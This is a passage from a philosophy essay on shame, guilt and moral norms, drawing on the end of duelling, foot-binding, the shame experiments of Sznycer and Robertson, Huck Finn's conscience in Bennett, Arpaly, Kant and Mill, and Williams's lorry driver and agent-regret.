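The arguments against duelling were centuries old by 1829, so they cannot by themselves explain why duelling stopped a generation later. According to Appiah, the code of honour itself changed. A duel showed that both men belonged to the class entitled to fight one, but it no longer showed this once men outside that class took up duelling. In 1614 Francis Bacon, then attorney general, predicted that men of birth would abandon the practice once barber-surgeons and butchers began to duel. In 1859 the Liberal politician Richard Cobden recalled that some linen drapers' assistants had gone out to fight duels one Sunday morning, after which the upper classes thought the practice infamous. Meanwhile, the aristocracy was losing power to businessmen and officials, who saw duelling as one of its pretensions.

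Ridicule was well suited to attacking duelling because men duelled to win respect. A man who fought to avoid looking like a coward could bear being called a sinner or a criminal, but he had much less reason to fight if it made him look foolish. In 1852, the two members of parliament for Canterbury fought what was perhaps the last duel between gentlemen in England. They and their seconds had to share the only cab at the station to reach the field. *The Times* ran a witty article about it, and one contemporary concluded that ridicule had done more than morality to end duelling.

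The historian in The New York Review of Books doubts that moral argument mattered so little, arguing that the rise of new classes and a wider public gave the old moral and legal arguments new force. Cobden's mocking anecdote was told long afterwards and is poor evidence of what aristocrats had been thinking. The Victorian Web attributes the decline of duelling more to public pressure than to the courts, but public pressure can include moral disapproval as well as ridicule. Gentlemen could also defend their reputations in the newspapers.

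There is better evidence that what gentlemen found shameful had changed. In 1829 a gentleman would have been ashamed to refuse a challenge, but by the 1850s he would have been ashamed to issue one. He wanted respect as much as before, but had to meet a different standard to earn it.

### Mackie's account of foot-binding

Foot-binding appeared during the Song dynasty (960–1279) and was an established tradition by the Ming (1368–1644). When a girl was about six to eight, her family bent her four smaller toes under the foot, forced the sole towards the heel, and kept the foot tightly bandaged day and night until it formed a pointed shape about four inches long. The first six to ten years were extremely painful, and by one estimate a tenth of girls did not survive.

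In *Ending Footbinding and Infibulation*, Mackie (1996) tried to explain why foot-binding lasted so long and then ended within a generation. China's Manchu rulers tried to abolish it in 1665 with severe penalties, but failed. Yet in Tinghsien, a conservative rural area south of Beijing, the proportion of women with bound feet fell from 99% in 1889 to 94% in 1899 and to zero in 1919. These figures are presumably for successive generations of girls, since many older women with bound feet must still have been alive in 1919.

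Mackie argues that foot-binding was a convention in a narrower sense than Turiel's, one he took from the economist Thomas Schelling. In such a convention, each person's best choice depends on what other people choose. Driving on the left is an example. Sweden moved all its traffic from the left to the right in 1967, but a single driver who switched early to set an example would have risked a fatal crash.

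Chinese parents bound their daughters' feet to secure them a proper marriage. Women believed that men would not marry a woman with natural feet, and men believed that such a woman would be unfaithful. Even parents who thought the practice useless felt obliged to continue it.

The following example uses invented numbers that follow the pattern of Mackie's diagram. Suppose 101 families, each with a son and a daughter, marry among themselves. Each family scores binding and natural feet by how well its daughter would marry, minus the harm binding does to her through pain and poor health. If all the other families bind, binding scores 40 points and natural feet score 0. Each other family that gives up binding adds 1 point to the score for natural feet, because its son becomes a possible husband for a girl with natural feet. It also adds 0.2 points to the score for binding, because bound feet are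 a greater distinction when fewer girls have them.

| Other families that have given up binding | Binding, before a campaign | Natural feet, before a campaign | Binding, after a campaign | Natural feet, after a campaign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 0 | 30 | 5 |
| 20 | 44 | 20 | 34 | 25 |
| 45 | 49 | 45 | 39 | 50 |
| 100 | 60 | 100 | 50 | 105 |

Before any campaign, a family that stops foot-binding alone falls from 40 points to 0, but if all the families stopped, each would rise to 100.

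Suppose 46 families form an association and agree to stop binding. Each member has 45 others to marry among and scores 45, which is better than the 40 it had when everybody was binding. But a member that went back to binding would score 49, so something has to keep members from breaking the agreement. Outsiders also still do better by binding, because natural feet are the better choice only once more than 50 other families have stopped binding.

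The association then persuades people that binding is more harmful than they had thought and that natural feet are healthier. In the example, this takes 10 points off binding and adds 5 to natural feet. A family now does better with natural feet once 32 others have stopped binding, and the association is already larger than that. The remaining 55 families therefore stop without making any pledge.

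In 1874 missionaries founded for their converts the first association against foot-binding, copying the pledge American temperance campaigners took to give up alcohol. Members promised not to bind their daughters' feet and not to let their sons marry women with bound feet. The promise about sons mattered as much as the one about daughters, because it gave girls with unbound feet men to marry. Families had kept binding to protect their honour, but because members made the pledge publicly, they would now lose honour by breaking it. A Chinese Anti-Footbinding Society, founded in 1897 with headquarters in Shanghai, eventually had 300,000 members.

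The campaigners also told people that no other country bound girls' feet and that foreigners laughed at China for it. The reformer Kang Youwei wrote to the throne in the 1890s that the custom was a shame to the country and made it a laughingstock. Appiah puts this shame at the centre of his explanation. But Kang also argued that women with bound feet had weak children and that this endangered a country competing with others. According to the review in The New York Review of Books, that argument was new, contrary to Appiah's claim that nobody had discovered new arguments, and Kang's memorandum did not prompt the government's edict against foot-binding four years later.

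Mackie applied the same model to female genital mutilation and offers evidence of a similar trap. In a 1980 survey of 110 Somali university students, 60% of the women and 58% of the men wanted to abolish the practice, but 66% of the women and 50% of the men planned to have it done to their daughters. The sample was small and unusually educated, but these are the answers one would expect if people were following a practice that many of them wanted to end.

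### Bossen and Gates on the value of girls' work

The anthropologists Laurel Bossen and Hill Gates think that foot-binding in the countryside had more to do with work. According to CNN (2017), they interviewed just under 1,800 elderly women in several parts of rural China, from the last generation with bound feet. Foot-binding had lasted longest where families could still profit from making goods such as cloth at home. Bossen thinks that binding made young girls sit still for hours at dull handwork, and that it died out when factory-made and imported cloth destroyed the value of what they produced. According to a review by Lin Jiao, their book *Bound Feet, Young Hands* attributes the end of village foot-binding to industrialisation rather than to fashion, education or political campaigns.

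One woman's account in Bossen and Gates's *Bound Feet, Young Hands* includes both marriage and work as motives for foot-binding. When she was seven, her mother bound her feet in a field of flowering buckwheat, hit her when she cried, and told her that with such big feet she would never find a husband's family. Her mother then made her walk home and sat her down to spin thread.

Mackie saw some of Gates's findings before he published his own article. Her respondents had almost never heard propaganda against foot-binding, which is a problem for an account that relies on campaigns. He replied that the associations might have influenced villagers indirectly. He also argued that the two explanations are compatible, because Gates had found that families openly weighed a better marriage against the need for heavy labour. She had also found that foot-binding ended quickly wherever it ended, as his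 model predicts.

The economic explanation also fits the example with 101 families. If factory cloth took away the income that made binding worthwhile, and the value of binding fell from 40 points to below 0, every family would stop without a pledge. A smaller fall would make it easier for an association to succeed. Bossen and Gates therefore have the better explanation of why villages differed and why many of them needed no campaign. Mackie's model explains why families that disliked the practice continued it, and why they then stopped together. Neither explanation requires mothers to have thought foot-binding morally right.

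### Whose eyes matter

Shame kept both practices going, although people had condemned them on moral grounds for centuries. It also helped to end duelling and, at least among educated Chinese, foot-binding. This raises the question of whether people's shame depends on their own view of what they have done or on other people's view of them.

The American anthropologist Ruth Benedict gave the second answer in *The Chrysanthemum and the Sword* (1946), a study of Japan that grew out of her wartime work for the United States government. She distinguished shame cultures, which rely on external sanctions, from guilt cultures, which teach absolute standards and rely on conscience. She wrote that shame is a reaction to other people's criticism and needs a real or imagined audience, whereas a person can feel guilty about something nobody else knows. Confession, she added, relieves guilt but not shame,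 because it only tells more people about the fault.

If Benedict is right, shame belongs with custom and guilt with morality. The British philosopher Bernard Williams rejected this kind of division in *Shame and Necessity* (1993), which defended the ancient Greeks against scholars who thought their ethics of shame amounted to caring about appearances. Williams agreed that shame involves the idea of being seen, but he argued that the watcher may be imaginary. The watcher may also be someone whose judgement one respects, and who would accept the same judgement if the positions were reversed.

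Williams's best-known example is Ajax in Sophocles' play. The goddess Athena drives Ajax mad, and he slaughters a herd of animals that he mistakes for the Greek commanders. When he recovers, he asks how he could face his father, a celebrated warrior, and he kills himself. His father is far away, but Ajax imagines his father's eyes on him because his father represents the standards Ajax has lived by. Williams thinks such shame can express a person's own convictions about how to live, and that the imagined watcher keeps those convictions from being purely private opinions.

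Appiah gives a similar account of honour. He says contempt hurts because the other person is applying a standard that is "my standard, too". Kang was ashamed of foot-binding because he agreed with the foreigners that it was cruel, not only because their contempt was bad for China. But Appiah also mentions a kind of shame that fits this account less well. Many people who have been raped feel ashamed even though they know they did nothing wrong. He thinks their shame comes from the humiliation of having been powerless.

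### Experiments on what triggers shame

Psychologists have tried to find out whether shame depends on a person's own failings or on the prospect of others thinking less of them. In *Shame closely tracks the threat of devaluation by others, even across cultures*, Sznycer, Tooby and colleagues (2016) tested the idea that shame evolved as a defence against losing other people's goodwill. Inverse reports that they gave 900 people in the United States, India and Israel about two dozen scenarios involving things like stinginess, infidelity and physical weakness. Some participants said how badly they would think of the person in each scenario, and others said how much shame they would feel if they were that person. The two sets of answers matched closely.

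A later study found the same pattern in 15 small-scale societies. In *Constancy of the architecture of shame across cultures is due to biological, not cultural, evolution*, Bownds (2018) quotes the researchers as finding that people's shame matched even the disapproval of foreign audiences. Leda Cosmides, one of the researchers, explains in UC Santa Barbara's *The Universality of Shame* that shame would be of little use if people learned what others disapprove of only after acting, so they have to estimate the disapproval beforehand. This would explain why an imagined audience is enough to cause shame.

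These studies cannot settle the question. Most people think infidelity is wrong and also think less of anyone who commits it, so an unfaithful husband's shame could come from having done wrong or from other people's low opinion of him. Robertson, Sznycer and colleagues (2018), in *The true trigger of shame*, therefore looked for cases where a person has done nothing wrong but other people think they have.

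In the first experiment, American adults imagined working as a waiter in a bar where five colleagues share their tips. The waiter needs change, so he puts a $50 bill from his own wallet into the tip box and takes out $50 in smaller bills. In one version he is alone. In another, two colleagues come in as he is taking the money out, but they are looking for a lost phone and may not have noticed. In the third, they stare straight at him.

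Participants rated how much shame they would feel from 1 to 5. They expected more shame with the distracted colleagues than with nobody there (p = 0.02), and still more with the staring colleagues, though the evidence for this second difference was weaker (p = 0.09). Both differences were clear in their answers to nine further questions about reactions such as avoiding eye contact and wanting to leave. The paper reports 277 participants, but its statistical tests correspond to only about 160.

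In the second experiment, 57 women students met in groups of four to six and then played a game on computers in separate cubicles. Each had earned tokens worth two cents each, which she could keep or put into a common fund. The experimenters multiplied the fund by at least 1.5 and divided it equally, so the group did best if everybody gave everything, but each woman did best by keeping her own tokens. On average the women gave 67% of their tokens. The experimenters then used the computers to tell each woman, falsely, that all the others had given 100%.

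Next, the experimenters assigned the women at random to one of two messages. They told some that everybody wanted to keep working with them. They told the rest that nobody did, and showed them comments such as "I don't like being with people who won't help." The rejected women reported more shame (r = 0.37, p = 0.005). The amount a woman had given made no detectable difference to her shame.

The 25 participants who had given everything are the most interesting, because they could not have been more generous. Among them, the 13 who were rejected felt more shame than the 12 who were not, by about as much as in the whole group (r = 0.33). With so few people, this difference could easily be due to chance. The reported p-value of 0.055 comes from a one-sided test, and the usual two-sided test would give about 0.11.

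The experiments are good evidence that people can feel shame without having done anything wrong, but much weaker evidence that wrongdoing has no effect of its own. Keeping a few two-cent tokens is not a serious offence, and the women who did it may have thought they had given a fair amount. Neither experiment included a thief whom nobody saw. If such a person felt ashamed, other people's opinion of him could not fully explain it, unless he was imagining what they would think. Robertson and colleagues mention earlier research on people's accounts of real episodes, which found that shame was no less likely, relative to guilt, when people were alone. This counts against a simple version of Benedict's contrast.

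The experiments do not refute Williams either. The waiter's colleagues are mistaken about what happened, but they are right that stealing from the tip box is wrong, and he agrees. To test Williams's idea, researchers would have to measure how much shame people feel before an audience whose standards they reject, for example how much a pacifist feels among duellists.

### Shame and the boundary of morality

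We cannot use shame to distinguish moral norms from customs and traditions. It helped sustain duelling despite opposition from the law and the churches, and foot-binding despite imperial edicts. The waiter can feel shame without breaking any norm. This is a problem for anyone who identifies a moral norm by the shame that follows a breach, but less of a problem for Hart, who never claimed that everything people are ashamed of is immoral.

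Williams's account leaves shame an important place in morality. Someone who imagines a watcher with high moral standards may be too ashamed to tell a lie, even one that nobody would discover. But the moral content comes from the standards the person attributes to the watcher. If Winchilsea had imagined an equally respected watcher who believed in duelling, the same capacity for shame would have led him to the duel at Battersea Fields.

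Guilt depends more than shame does on what people believe they have done. Suppose the woman in the farming village had never promised to help with the hay, but her neighbour misheard her and told the other villagers that she had broken her word. She might well blush when she met them, but she would have no broken promise to feel guilty about.

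## Huckleberry Finn: duty, the law and the freedom to choose

People feel guilty about what they believe was wrong, and they can be mistaken about that. In Mark Twain's *The Adventures of Huckleberry Finn* (1884), Huck, a white boy running away from an abusive home, travels down the Mississippi on a raft with Jim, who is escaping from slavery. Helping Jim is the best thing Huck does, but he feels guilty about it because he knows the law forbids it and he also thinks it is wrong.

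### On the raft

In chapter 16, Huck and Jim are near the place where Jim will become legally free. Jim trembles with excitement, and Huck trembles too, because he has realised that he will be to blame. He tells himself that he never persuaded Jim to run away, but he knew what Jim was doing and could have paddled ashore and told somebody. He also thinks that Jim's owner, Miss Watson, had done nothing to deserve such treatment from him. Jim then says that he will save up to buy his wife and children out of slavery, and arrange to steal the children if he cannot buy them. This horrifies Huck, because the children belong to a man who has never harmed him. He decides to report Jim, and at once feels "light as a feather".

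Huck sets off in the canoe, pretending he is going to scout. Jim calls after him that Huck is the only friend he has now, and the only white gentleman who ever kept a promise to him. Huck feels sick but keeps paddling. Two men hunting for runaway slaves stop him and ask whether the man on his raft is white or black. Huck tries to tell them, cannot get the words out, and says, "He's white." He then keeps them away from the raft by pretending the man is his father and has smallpox.

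Afterwards Huck is sure he has done wrong. But he reckons he would feel just as bad if he had given Jim up, so he resolves to do "whichever come handiest at the time". Much later in *The Adventures of Huckleberry Finn*, he writes a letter that would return Jim to Miss Watson, and feels "washed clean of sin". Then he remembers floating along with Jim, talking and singing. He says, "All right, then, I'll GO to hell," and tears the letter up.

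Everything Huck has learned counts against Jim. Jim is Miss Watson's property under the law, and local custom treats owning a slave like owning anything else. Holton's *Moral Blindsight and Huckleberry Finn* quotes Twain's autobiography, in which he recalls preachers who taught that God approved of slavery and read out Bible texts to prove it. People in Missouri, where Twain grew up, thought it important to return runaways and felt guilty if they did not. In Hart's terms, the duty to return runaways was part of their positive morality as well as their law.

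### Bennett on sympathy and bad morality

Jonathan Bennett made the episode famous among philosophers with *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn* (1974). He calls a morality bad if he deeply disapproves of its principles, but it is still a morality if the person who holds it sincerely accepts those principles and struggles to live up to them. By sympathy he means any fellow-feeling, such as pity for someone's loneliness or reluctance to bring misfortune on them. Sympathy is a feeling, not a judgement about what one ought to do, and it can conflict with good principles too. A mother whose sick child screams at the sight of the doctor might do wrong if she sent the doctor away out of pity.

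Bennett points out that all Huck's reasons are for giving Jim up. Huck thinks about what Miss Watson has done to deserve this, who owns the children Jim means to steal, and what he could have done to prevent the escape. When Jim speaks of friendship, Huck finds that his determination has gone, and when Jim mentions the promise, Huck feels sick. Bennett concludes that Huck does the right thing out of weakness of will.

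Bennett compares Huck with two men whose principles overrode their sympathies. Heinrich Himmler, who commanded the SS and the Nazi concentration camps, told his generals that they had seen a thousand corpses lying together and had "remained decent fellows". Bennett takes this to mean that Himmler kept his human sympathies but acted against them on principle, and that doing so gave him nausea and stomach convulsions.

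Jonathan Edwards, an eighteenth-century Calvinist theologian in New England, seems to have had few such sympathies to overcome. He argued that a punishment should be exactly as bad as the crime, that any crime against an infinitely excellent God is infinitely bad, and that sinners therefore deserve to suffer for ever. He also said that the saints in heaven would rejoice at the sight. Edwards thought that God wills this punishment because it is just, so its justice does not depend on God's will. He would therefore have passed Turiel's question about authority, even with God as the authority.

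Holton shows that Bennett was wrong about Himmler. Earlier in the same speech, Himmler said that the SS must be decent to people of their own blood "and to no one else", and that worrying about the others would be a crime against that blood. His stomach pains went back at least to 1928, years before the murders. Himmler therefore resembles Edwards more than Bennett thought. The speech is still relevant because an SS man who accepted it could have felt guilty about pitying his victims. Huck himself is a better example of principle overriding sympathy that someone actually feels, during the minutes when he feels sick and goes on paddling.

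Huck assumes that the morality he learned is the only one, so he gives up on morality altogether. Bennett thinks he should have revised his principles instead. People can test their principles against their sympathies, as the poet Wilfred Owen did when the sight of gas casualties in the First World War turned him against the maxim that it is sweet and fitting to die for one's country. Bennett does not think sympathy should always override principle. He believes it was right to fight on the Allied side in the Second World War, and that a soldier should not have let its horrors make him a pacifist. People also need principles for the times when they are too angry or depressed to feel much for anyone.

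### Arpaly's defence of Huck

In *Moral Worth*, Nomy Arpaly (2002) thinks Huck deserves more credit than Bennett gives him. On Bennett's reading, she says, Huck is merely a soft-hearted, racist boy who happens to do something good. She argues that a person deserves praise for a right action if he does it for the reasons that make it right. Kant's grocer, who charges fair prices to protect his profits, fails this test because his reason has nothing to do with why fair prices are right.

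Wanting to do right is not enough to deserve praise. Arpaly imagines Ron, an extremist who believes that killing is wrong only if the victim is a fellow Jew. He would like to kill Tamara but refrains because she is Jewish and he wants to do the right thing. He deserves no praise, because her ethnicity has nothing to do with why killing her would be wrong.

In Arpaly's reading, Huck's weeks with Jim gradually give him the impression that Jim is a person like himself. They share a language and the same superstitions, and at one point Huck surprises himself by apologising to Jim. He never reflects on any of this, so his opinions about slavery do not change. But if he cannot betray Jim because Jim is a person, he acts for a good moral reason without knowing that it is one. Arpaly calls him a good boy with imperfect knowledge.

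The episode's details favour her reading over Bennett's. If Huck merely shrank from causing pain, one would expect the thought of Jim in chains to stop him. Instead, his resolve weakens when Jim talks of friendship and of a promise kept, which matter between people who treat each other as equals.

James Montmarquet objected that Huck deserves no praise because he does not believe that he should help Jim. *Huck Finn, Moral Reasons and Sympathy* (2012) replies that many of our everyday moral responses to other people do not depend on such beliefs.

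Holton doubts that Huck is so unaware of his reasons. When Twain read the episode aloud on a tour in 1895, he added a line in which Huck cannot tell "whether I was doing right or doing wrong". In his notes for the tour, Twain described a collision between "a sound heart & a deformed conscience". Holton infers that Huck already half recognises Jim's moral claim on him. He adds that people like to think well of themselves, so someone acting for good moral reasons would usually notice.

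This is probably true of most people, but the evidence about Huck is mixed. Twain added the line about ten years after the novel appeared, and in the published text Huck says that he "knowed very well" he had done wrong. Arpaly has also replied that her argument depends only on whether someone could act as she describes, not on what Twain meant.

### What Kant thought nobody can be forced to do

Huck believes he has a duty to give Jim up. Kant and Mill, writing about seventy years apart, gave different accounts of what a duty is and how it motivates people.

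For Kant, giving a law involves making an action a duty and attaching an incentive to it. Juridical lawgiving allows any incentive, including fear of punishment, so people satisfy it if they comply outwardly. Ethical lawgiving also requires them to act because it is their duty. This difference in incentives is the one that matters for Huck, although *On the Kantian distinction between Ethics and Right* argues that it is not the only one. The slave-hunters would have been satisfied if he had handed Jim over for a reward, but Huck wanted to do it because he believed it was right.

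A legal duty can also be an ethical one. In *The Metaphysical Elements of Ethics* (1797), Kant says that others may demand by right that a person's actions conform to the law, but not that the person obey out of respect for it. Other duties are purely ethical because they require people to adopt certain purposes, and Kant names two: one's own perfection and the happiness of others.

Kant argues that nobody can be forced to adopt a purpose. Other people may force a man to do things that serve their purposes, but a purpose becomes his own only if he freely adopts it. Forcing him to adopt one is therefore a contradiction. In *Introduction to the Metaphysics of Morals*, Kant concludes that a legislature may command actions that tend to produce a purpose, but cannot make anyone adopt it. A court could make the woman in the farming village pay for breaking a contract to bale hay, but it could not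 make her care whether her neighbour saved the hay.

The argument rules out threats as a way to give someone an end, but it does not rule out other kinds of influence. Huck's neighbours never needed to force him to care about Miss Watson's property, because he grew up among people who all cared about it and came to care too.

Kant's theory does not support Miss Watson's claim. In a table of possible legal relations, he leaves the place for beings with duties but no rights empty, because they would be people without legal personality, like slaves. He also held that everyone has a duty to treat humanity as an end. By Kant's standard, then, Huck is wrong about his duty. As far as Jim's freedom is concerned, Huck does right when he lies about who is on the raft, though Kant objected to lying even to a murderer. But since Huck does not act from duty, his action has no moral worth in Kant's sense.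 Kant would allow that kindness like Huck's deserves praise and encouragement, though not esteem.

In a later paper, *Moral Worth: You Can't Have it Both Ways*, Arpaly points out that if trying to do right is what earns esteem, as Kant's followers hold, then people who honestly try but do wrong through a mistake about morality should escape blame. A boy who conscientiously returned a runaway slave would then be blameless, while Huck would earn no esteem for saving one. She argues that anyone who wants to esteem Huck has to give up the view that a concern to do right is enough to earn esteem. That is a lot to give up, because most people do think better of someone who at least tried, but it is hard to read chapter 16 and prefer a boy who would turn Jim in.

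### Mill and the pain of doing wrong

Mill, in *Utilitarianism* (1863), asked what moves people to do their duty, whatever they think it is. He counted affection for others among the external sanctions, along with the hope of favour and fear of displeasure from other people or from God. He wrote that the internal sanction is always a pain in one's own mind, which in a person with a well-developed conscience may be strong enough to make a serious wrong seem impossible. To do wrong, people have to break through a mass of feeling, and if they do, they will probably feel it again afterwards as remorse.

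This describes Huck's guilt well, and his failure to betray Jim even better, since he tries to speak and cannot. Yet Mill would class Huck's affection for Jim as an external motive, even though nobody imposes it on him, and would class the guilt about Miss Watson that he learned from his neighbours as internal.

Kant thought that theories like this get things in the wrong order. He was answering the claim that people do their duty for the satisfaction it brings. He argued that a man can expect this satisfaction only if he already thinks of the act as his duty, so the satisfaction cannot be what makes him think so. Likewise, the woman in the village can dread remorse about the hay only because she already believes that she ought to keep her promise.

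Mill could accept this, because he was explaining what moves people and not what makes an act a duty. But he also claimed that the force of duty on a person is "exactly measured" by the strength of the feeling, which is doubtful. Huck describes his guilt as so bad that he almost wished he were dead, while his reluctance to betray Jim only takes the determination out of him, yet he acts on the reluctance. Nothing could ever count against Mill's claim if we assumed that the reluctance must have been the stronger feeling because Huck acted on it.

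A person may also do her duty without feeling anything in particular. Arpaly observes that people can care about morality while they are tired, depressed or even asleep. The woman might remember her promise on Saturday morning and get up to keep it. If she went only to avoid a weekend of remorse, she would be treating remorse much as other people treat a fine.

Feeling may still be necessary in a weaker sense. In *General Introduction to the Metaphysic of Morals*, Kant wrote that desire and aversion always involve pleasure or pain, and he thought that even the most depraved people feel some abhorrence of themselves when they do wrong. Mill said that morality has no hold on people who lack such feelings except through external sanctions. The psychopathic offenders who could tell moral rules from conventional ones, but had broken the moral ones anyway, fit Mill's claim, though they do not prove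 that a judgement alone can never move anybody. So acting from duty does not require a pang at the time, but it is less clear that duty could keep motivating someone who would never mind having failed in it.

### Three meanings of "free to choose"

According to the old view, moral norms presuppose that people are free to choose. Being free might mean that nobody coerces them, that they can do otherwise, or that they have made the norm their own.

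Jim lacks freedom from coercion. The law lets Miss Watson use force against him, and the men in the boat are there to apply it. Force cannot make him accept that he belongs to her, and he is already planning how to free his family. Huck risks punishment for helping Jim, but he hardly thinks about it, and nobody forces him to lie. Coercion affects blame because people are often excused for what they do under threat. But a person can have moral duties even under the harshest coercion, so the absence of coercion cannot be what makes a norm moral.

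It is less clear whether Huck could have done otherwise. *Neoptolemus and Huck Finn Reconsidered* (2024) makes a case for moral incapacity, which is being unable to bring oneself to do something because of the kind of person one is. Holton replies that it is easy to imagine Huck giving Jim up. If Huck could not have given Jim up, then on Hart's principle about excuses nobody could blame him for failing to, but he would not obviously deserve less credit for protecting his friend.

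Kant would not have thought this inability made Huck less free. He held that people are freer the less others can force them physically and the more the thought of duty can force them morally. His example is a man who will not give up a pleasure for any loss it may bring him, but gives it up at once when he realises it would make him neglect his sick father. The man cannot resist the call of duty, and Kant thinks this proves his freedom. The man's inability comes from what he cares about, whereas a machine might be unable to break a rule only because its designers had blocked the action.

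Making a norm one's own is closest to what Kant meant by moral freedom, and Huck has only some of that freedom. He sincerely accepts the rule that condemns him, so in one sense it is his. But he has never examined it, and never considers that a person cannot be owned and so cannot be stolen. He has not made the better rule his own either, because he thinks that protecting Jim is wicked. In chapter 31 he at least chooses deliberately, and accepts that he will go to hell, as he believes, for his choice.

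Blame depends mostly on whether a person could have done otherwise, but moral argument depends on something closer to whether they have made the norm their own. A reminder of the kind Hart describes, such as "That would be stealing", works on Huck because he accepts the rule, whether or not the rule deserves his respect.

### What guilt can tell a person

Huck feels relieved when he decides to betray Jim and miserable when he protects him. If he treated guilt as evidence of wrongdoing, he would conclude that he ought to have handed his friend over. Guilt can enforce an unjust law or custom as strongly as a sound moral norm, so feeling guilty about breaking a norm does not show that the norm is right.

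Mill wrote that punishment, approval and early training can cultivate conscience in almost any direction, until people feel bound by absurd or harmful things. Twain agreed that conscience "can be trained to approve any wild thing". In the version of the story he wrote for his 1896 tour, Huck complains that his conscience would have kept him awake for a week whichever way he had decided. Holton concludes that conscience checks a person's conduct against whatever standards he has absorbed, including contradictory ones, without establishing which are correct.

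Mill hoped that education would help, because he thought that when people learn to analyse their moral feelings, the purely artificial ones dissolve and those that rest on a natural concern for others survive. Something like this happened to Twain, who as a schoolboy saw nothing wrong with slavery. But many educated people defended slavery at length, and Arpaly finds no sign that the southern states were full of people who could not think. Edwards, a first-rate philosopher, likewise used his skill to justify eternal torture.

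Bennett's advice to test principles against sympathy might have helped Edwards if he had felt more sympathy. It describes Twain's experience quite well. At ten, Twain saw a man throw a lump of iron ore at a slave for doing something awkwardly, and the slave died within the hour. Twain believed that the owner had a right to kill the slave, but it still seemed wrong to him, though he could not have explained why. Nobody in the village approved of the killing or said much about it.

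## The lorry driver: remorse for what was not one's fault

Huck Finn feels guilty because he wrongly believes he has done something wicked. In his essay "Moral Luck" (1976), Bernard Williams describes a lorry driver who runs over a child and feels terrible even though he knows he did nothing wrong. Sussman (2014), in *Is Agent-Regret Rational?*, adds that the driver was sober, attentive and keeping to a safe speed when the child darted out in front of him.

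Williams called the driver's feeling agent-regret. Anyone who hears of the accident may regret that the child died, but only the driver can regret having killed him. Wojtowicz, in *Agent-regret, accidents, and respect*, says that ordinary regret is about "your being harmed" and agent-regret about "my harming you". A passenger in the cab who saw the same thing may be just as shaken, but she is a bystander to the death. She may send flowers, while the driver is likely to feel that he must do something for the parents, even though he knows that nothing could make up for their loss.

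Agent-regret also differs from remorse for a wrong. The philosopher Jordan MacKenzie, whose argument Wojtowicz discusses, contrasts the lorry driver with a careless one who is slightly drunk, without his glasses and not watching the road. The careless driver can think, "I should never have driven like that," and a man who ran the child down on purpose has far more to repent of. The lorry driver can only wish that he had taken another road or stopped for coffee. He knows that he did nothing wrong, so what he feels is not strictly remorse. Like remorse, though, it is about one particular victim and includes a longing to undo what happened.

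The feeling can also follow minor accidents. Wojtowicz mentions people who spill a stranger's pint or smash a vase through no fault of their own.

Friends will tell the driver that he could not have stopped in time, and Williams thought they would be right to. But Williams added that people would have doubts about a driver who accepted this too readily. Suppose the driver says that evening that it was very sad but plainly not his fault, and that he hopes to have the lorry back by Monday. All of this may be true, but he is talking about a death he caused as if he had only read about it.

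Experiments suggest that Williams was right about what people expect. In *"False Positive" Emotions, Responsibility, and Moral Character*, Anderson and colleagues (2021) ask why people feel guilty about accidents, such as spilling coffee on someone, even though most theories of blame imply that they are not at fault. They call these feelings "false positives" because the situation triggers them without justifying them. Their six studies supported the hypothesis that observers expect people to have these feelings.

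This does not show that the driver has good reason to feel as he does. Observers may value guilt over accidents only as a sign of character, much as people put up with a smoke alarm's false alarms because it will also go off for a fire. A man unmoved by a death he could not prevent might take too little care to avoid preventable ones.

### Is the driver making a mistake?

Hart held that "I could not help it" is always an excuse in morals, and the driver could not help it. One might conclude that his remorse is irrational, however natural. Suppose two lorry drivers leave the same depot and drive equally well, but a child runs out in front of one of them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* defines moral luck as any case where luck makes a moral difference, and notes that many people think there should be no such cases. If they are right, the two drivers are morally equal,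 and the unlucky one has nothing to reproach himself with.

His mistake would be common. According to Nautilus' *How considering false histories changes our moral judgments*, most people think luck should not affect moral judgement but let it affect their own. The article suggests this is because, when somebody gets hurt, somebody is often responsible. The driver may be making the same hasty inference, that he is at fault because somebody was hurt.

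The experience of people who have killed by accident makes it harder to dismiss the feeling as a mistake. Wojtowicz discusses a woman whom the journalist Alice Gregory interviewed for The New Yorker in 2017 and called Patricia. Sun glare blinded Patricia while she was driving, and she hit and killed a motorcyclist. She spent time in a hospital's suicide unit, and afterwards left home only for court dates and doctors' appointments. The motorcyclist's family took her to court, but Wojtowicz assumes for the sake of argument that she was not at fault. She could not bear her friends telling her it was just an accident. "I hit him!" she said. "Why does nobody understand this?"

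Patricia is right about what she wanted her friends to understand. Agent-regret would be mistaken if it included the thought "I was to blame", but "I killed him" is a different thought. Wojtowicz thinks Patricia does go wrong when she says that the accident cancels all the good she has ever done. Patricia had spent years volunteering for animal shelters, and the accident left the animals no worse off. So agent-regret can be fitting and still become disproportionate.

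Wojtowicz thinks agent-regret is fitting but is not guilt. He draws on a worry from Thomas Nagel's essay "Moral Luck": the more people see an action as the product of outside causes, the less they see anybody acting. Telling Patricia that it was just an accident can make it sound as if the death merely happened through her. But when a man picks up a vase, slips and drops it, the vase breaks because he decided to carry it. Patricia wrote to the state's attorney asking him to put her in prison. Wojtowicz suggests she wanted this because people punish only agents, so punishment would at least have acknowledged that she had killed someone, though it would also have falsely marked her as a wrongdoer.

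*Guilt without Perceived Wrongdoing* disputes the claim that the driver's feeling is not guilt. It argues that people can feel guilty about something bad that they merely caused, because guilt involves the sense that part of oneself is implicated in it. This disagreement is only partly about how to use the word "guilt". If people can feel guilty without believing they have done wrong, their guilt is weaker evidence that they think they have broken a moral norm.

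Other writers think people can be blamed for things they neither chose nor could have avoided. *Faultless Guilt* (2016) rejects the principle that only people at fault deserve blame and punishment, which it describes as perhaps the most canonical in criminal law. *Blameworthiness Without Culpability* looks for evidence about moral responsibility in the apologies people expect after accidents. But those apologies don't have to imply blame. As Wojtowicz points out, someone who explains what happened and says sorry may be assuring the victim that he never thought their safety unimportant. Blaming the lorry driver would also mean saying that he should have done something differently, and all we could say is that he should have stayed at home.

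MacKenzie and Sussman suggest that the driver might accept blame he does not deserve. The child's parents need someone to be angry with and perhaps later to forgive, and a careless driver gives them such a person. In a later version of his argument, which Wojtowicz quotes, Sussman writes that the careful driver can ease "the awful impotence of grief" by offering himself in the same role, though Sussman may not fully endorse this view.

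It would be generous, but Wojtowicz gives good reasons against making it a duty. The parents could not forgive the driver unless somebody pretended he had done wrong. Their anger might grow instead of fading if they came to think of him as malicious. Treating him like the careless driver would also make carelessness seem to matter less than it does.

So Hart's principle about blame still holds. The driver's case is harder to reconcile with the idea that moral feelings exist to enforce moral norms. He broke no norm, so his pain is not a penalty for breaking one, and remembering it could not teach him to drive better.

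### Paying without fault

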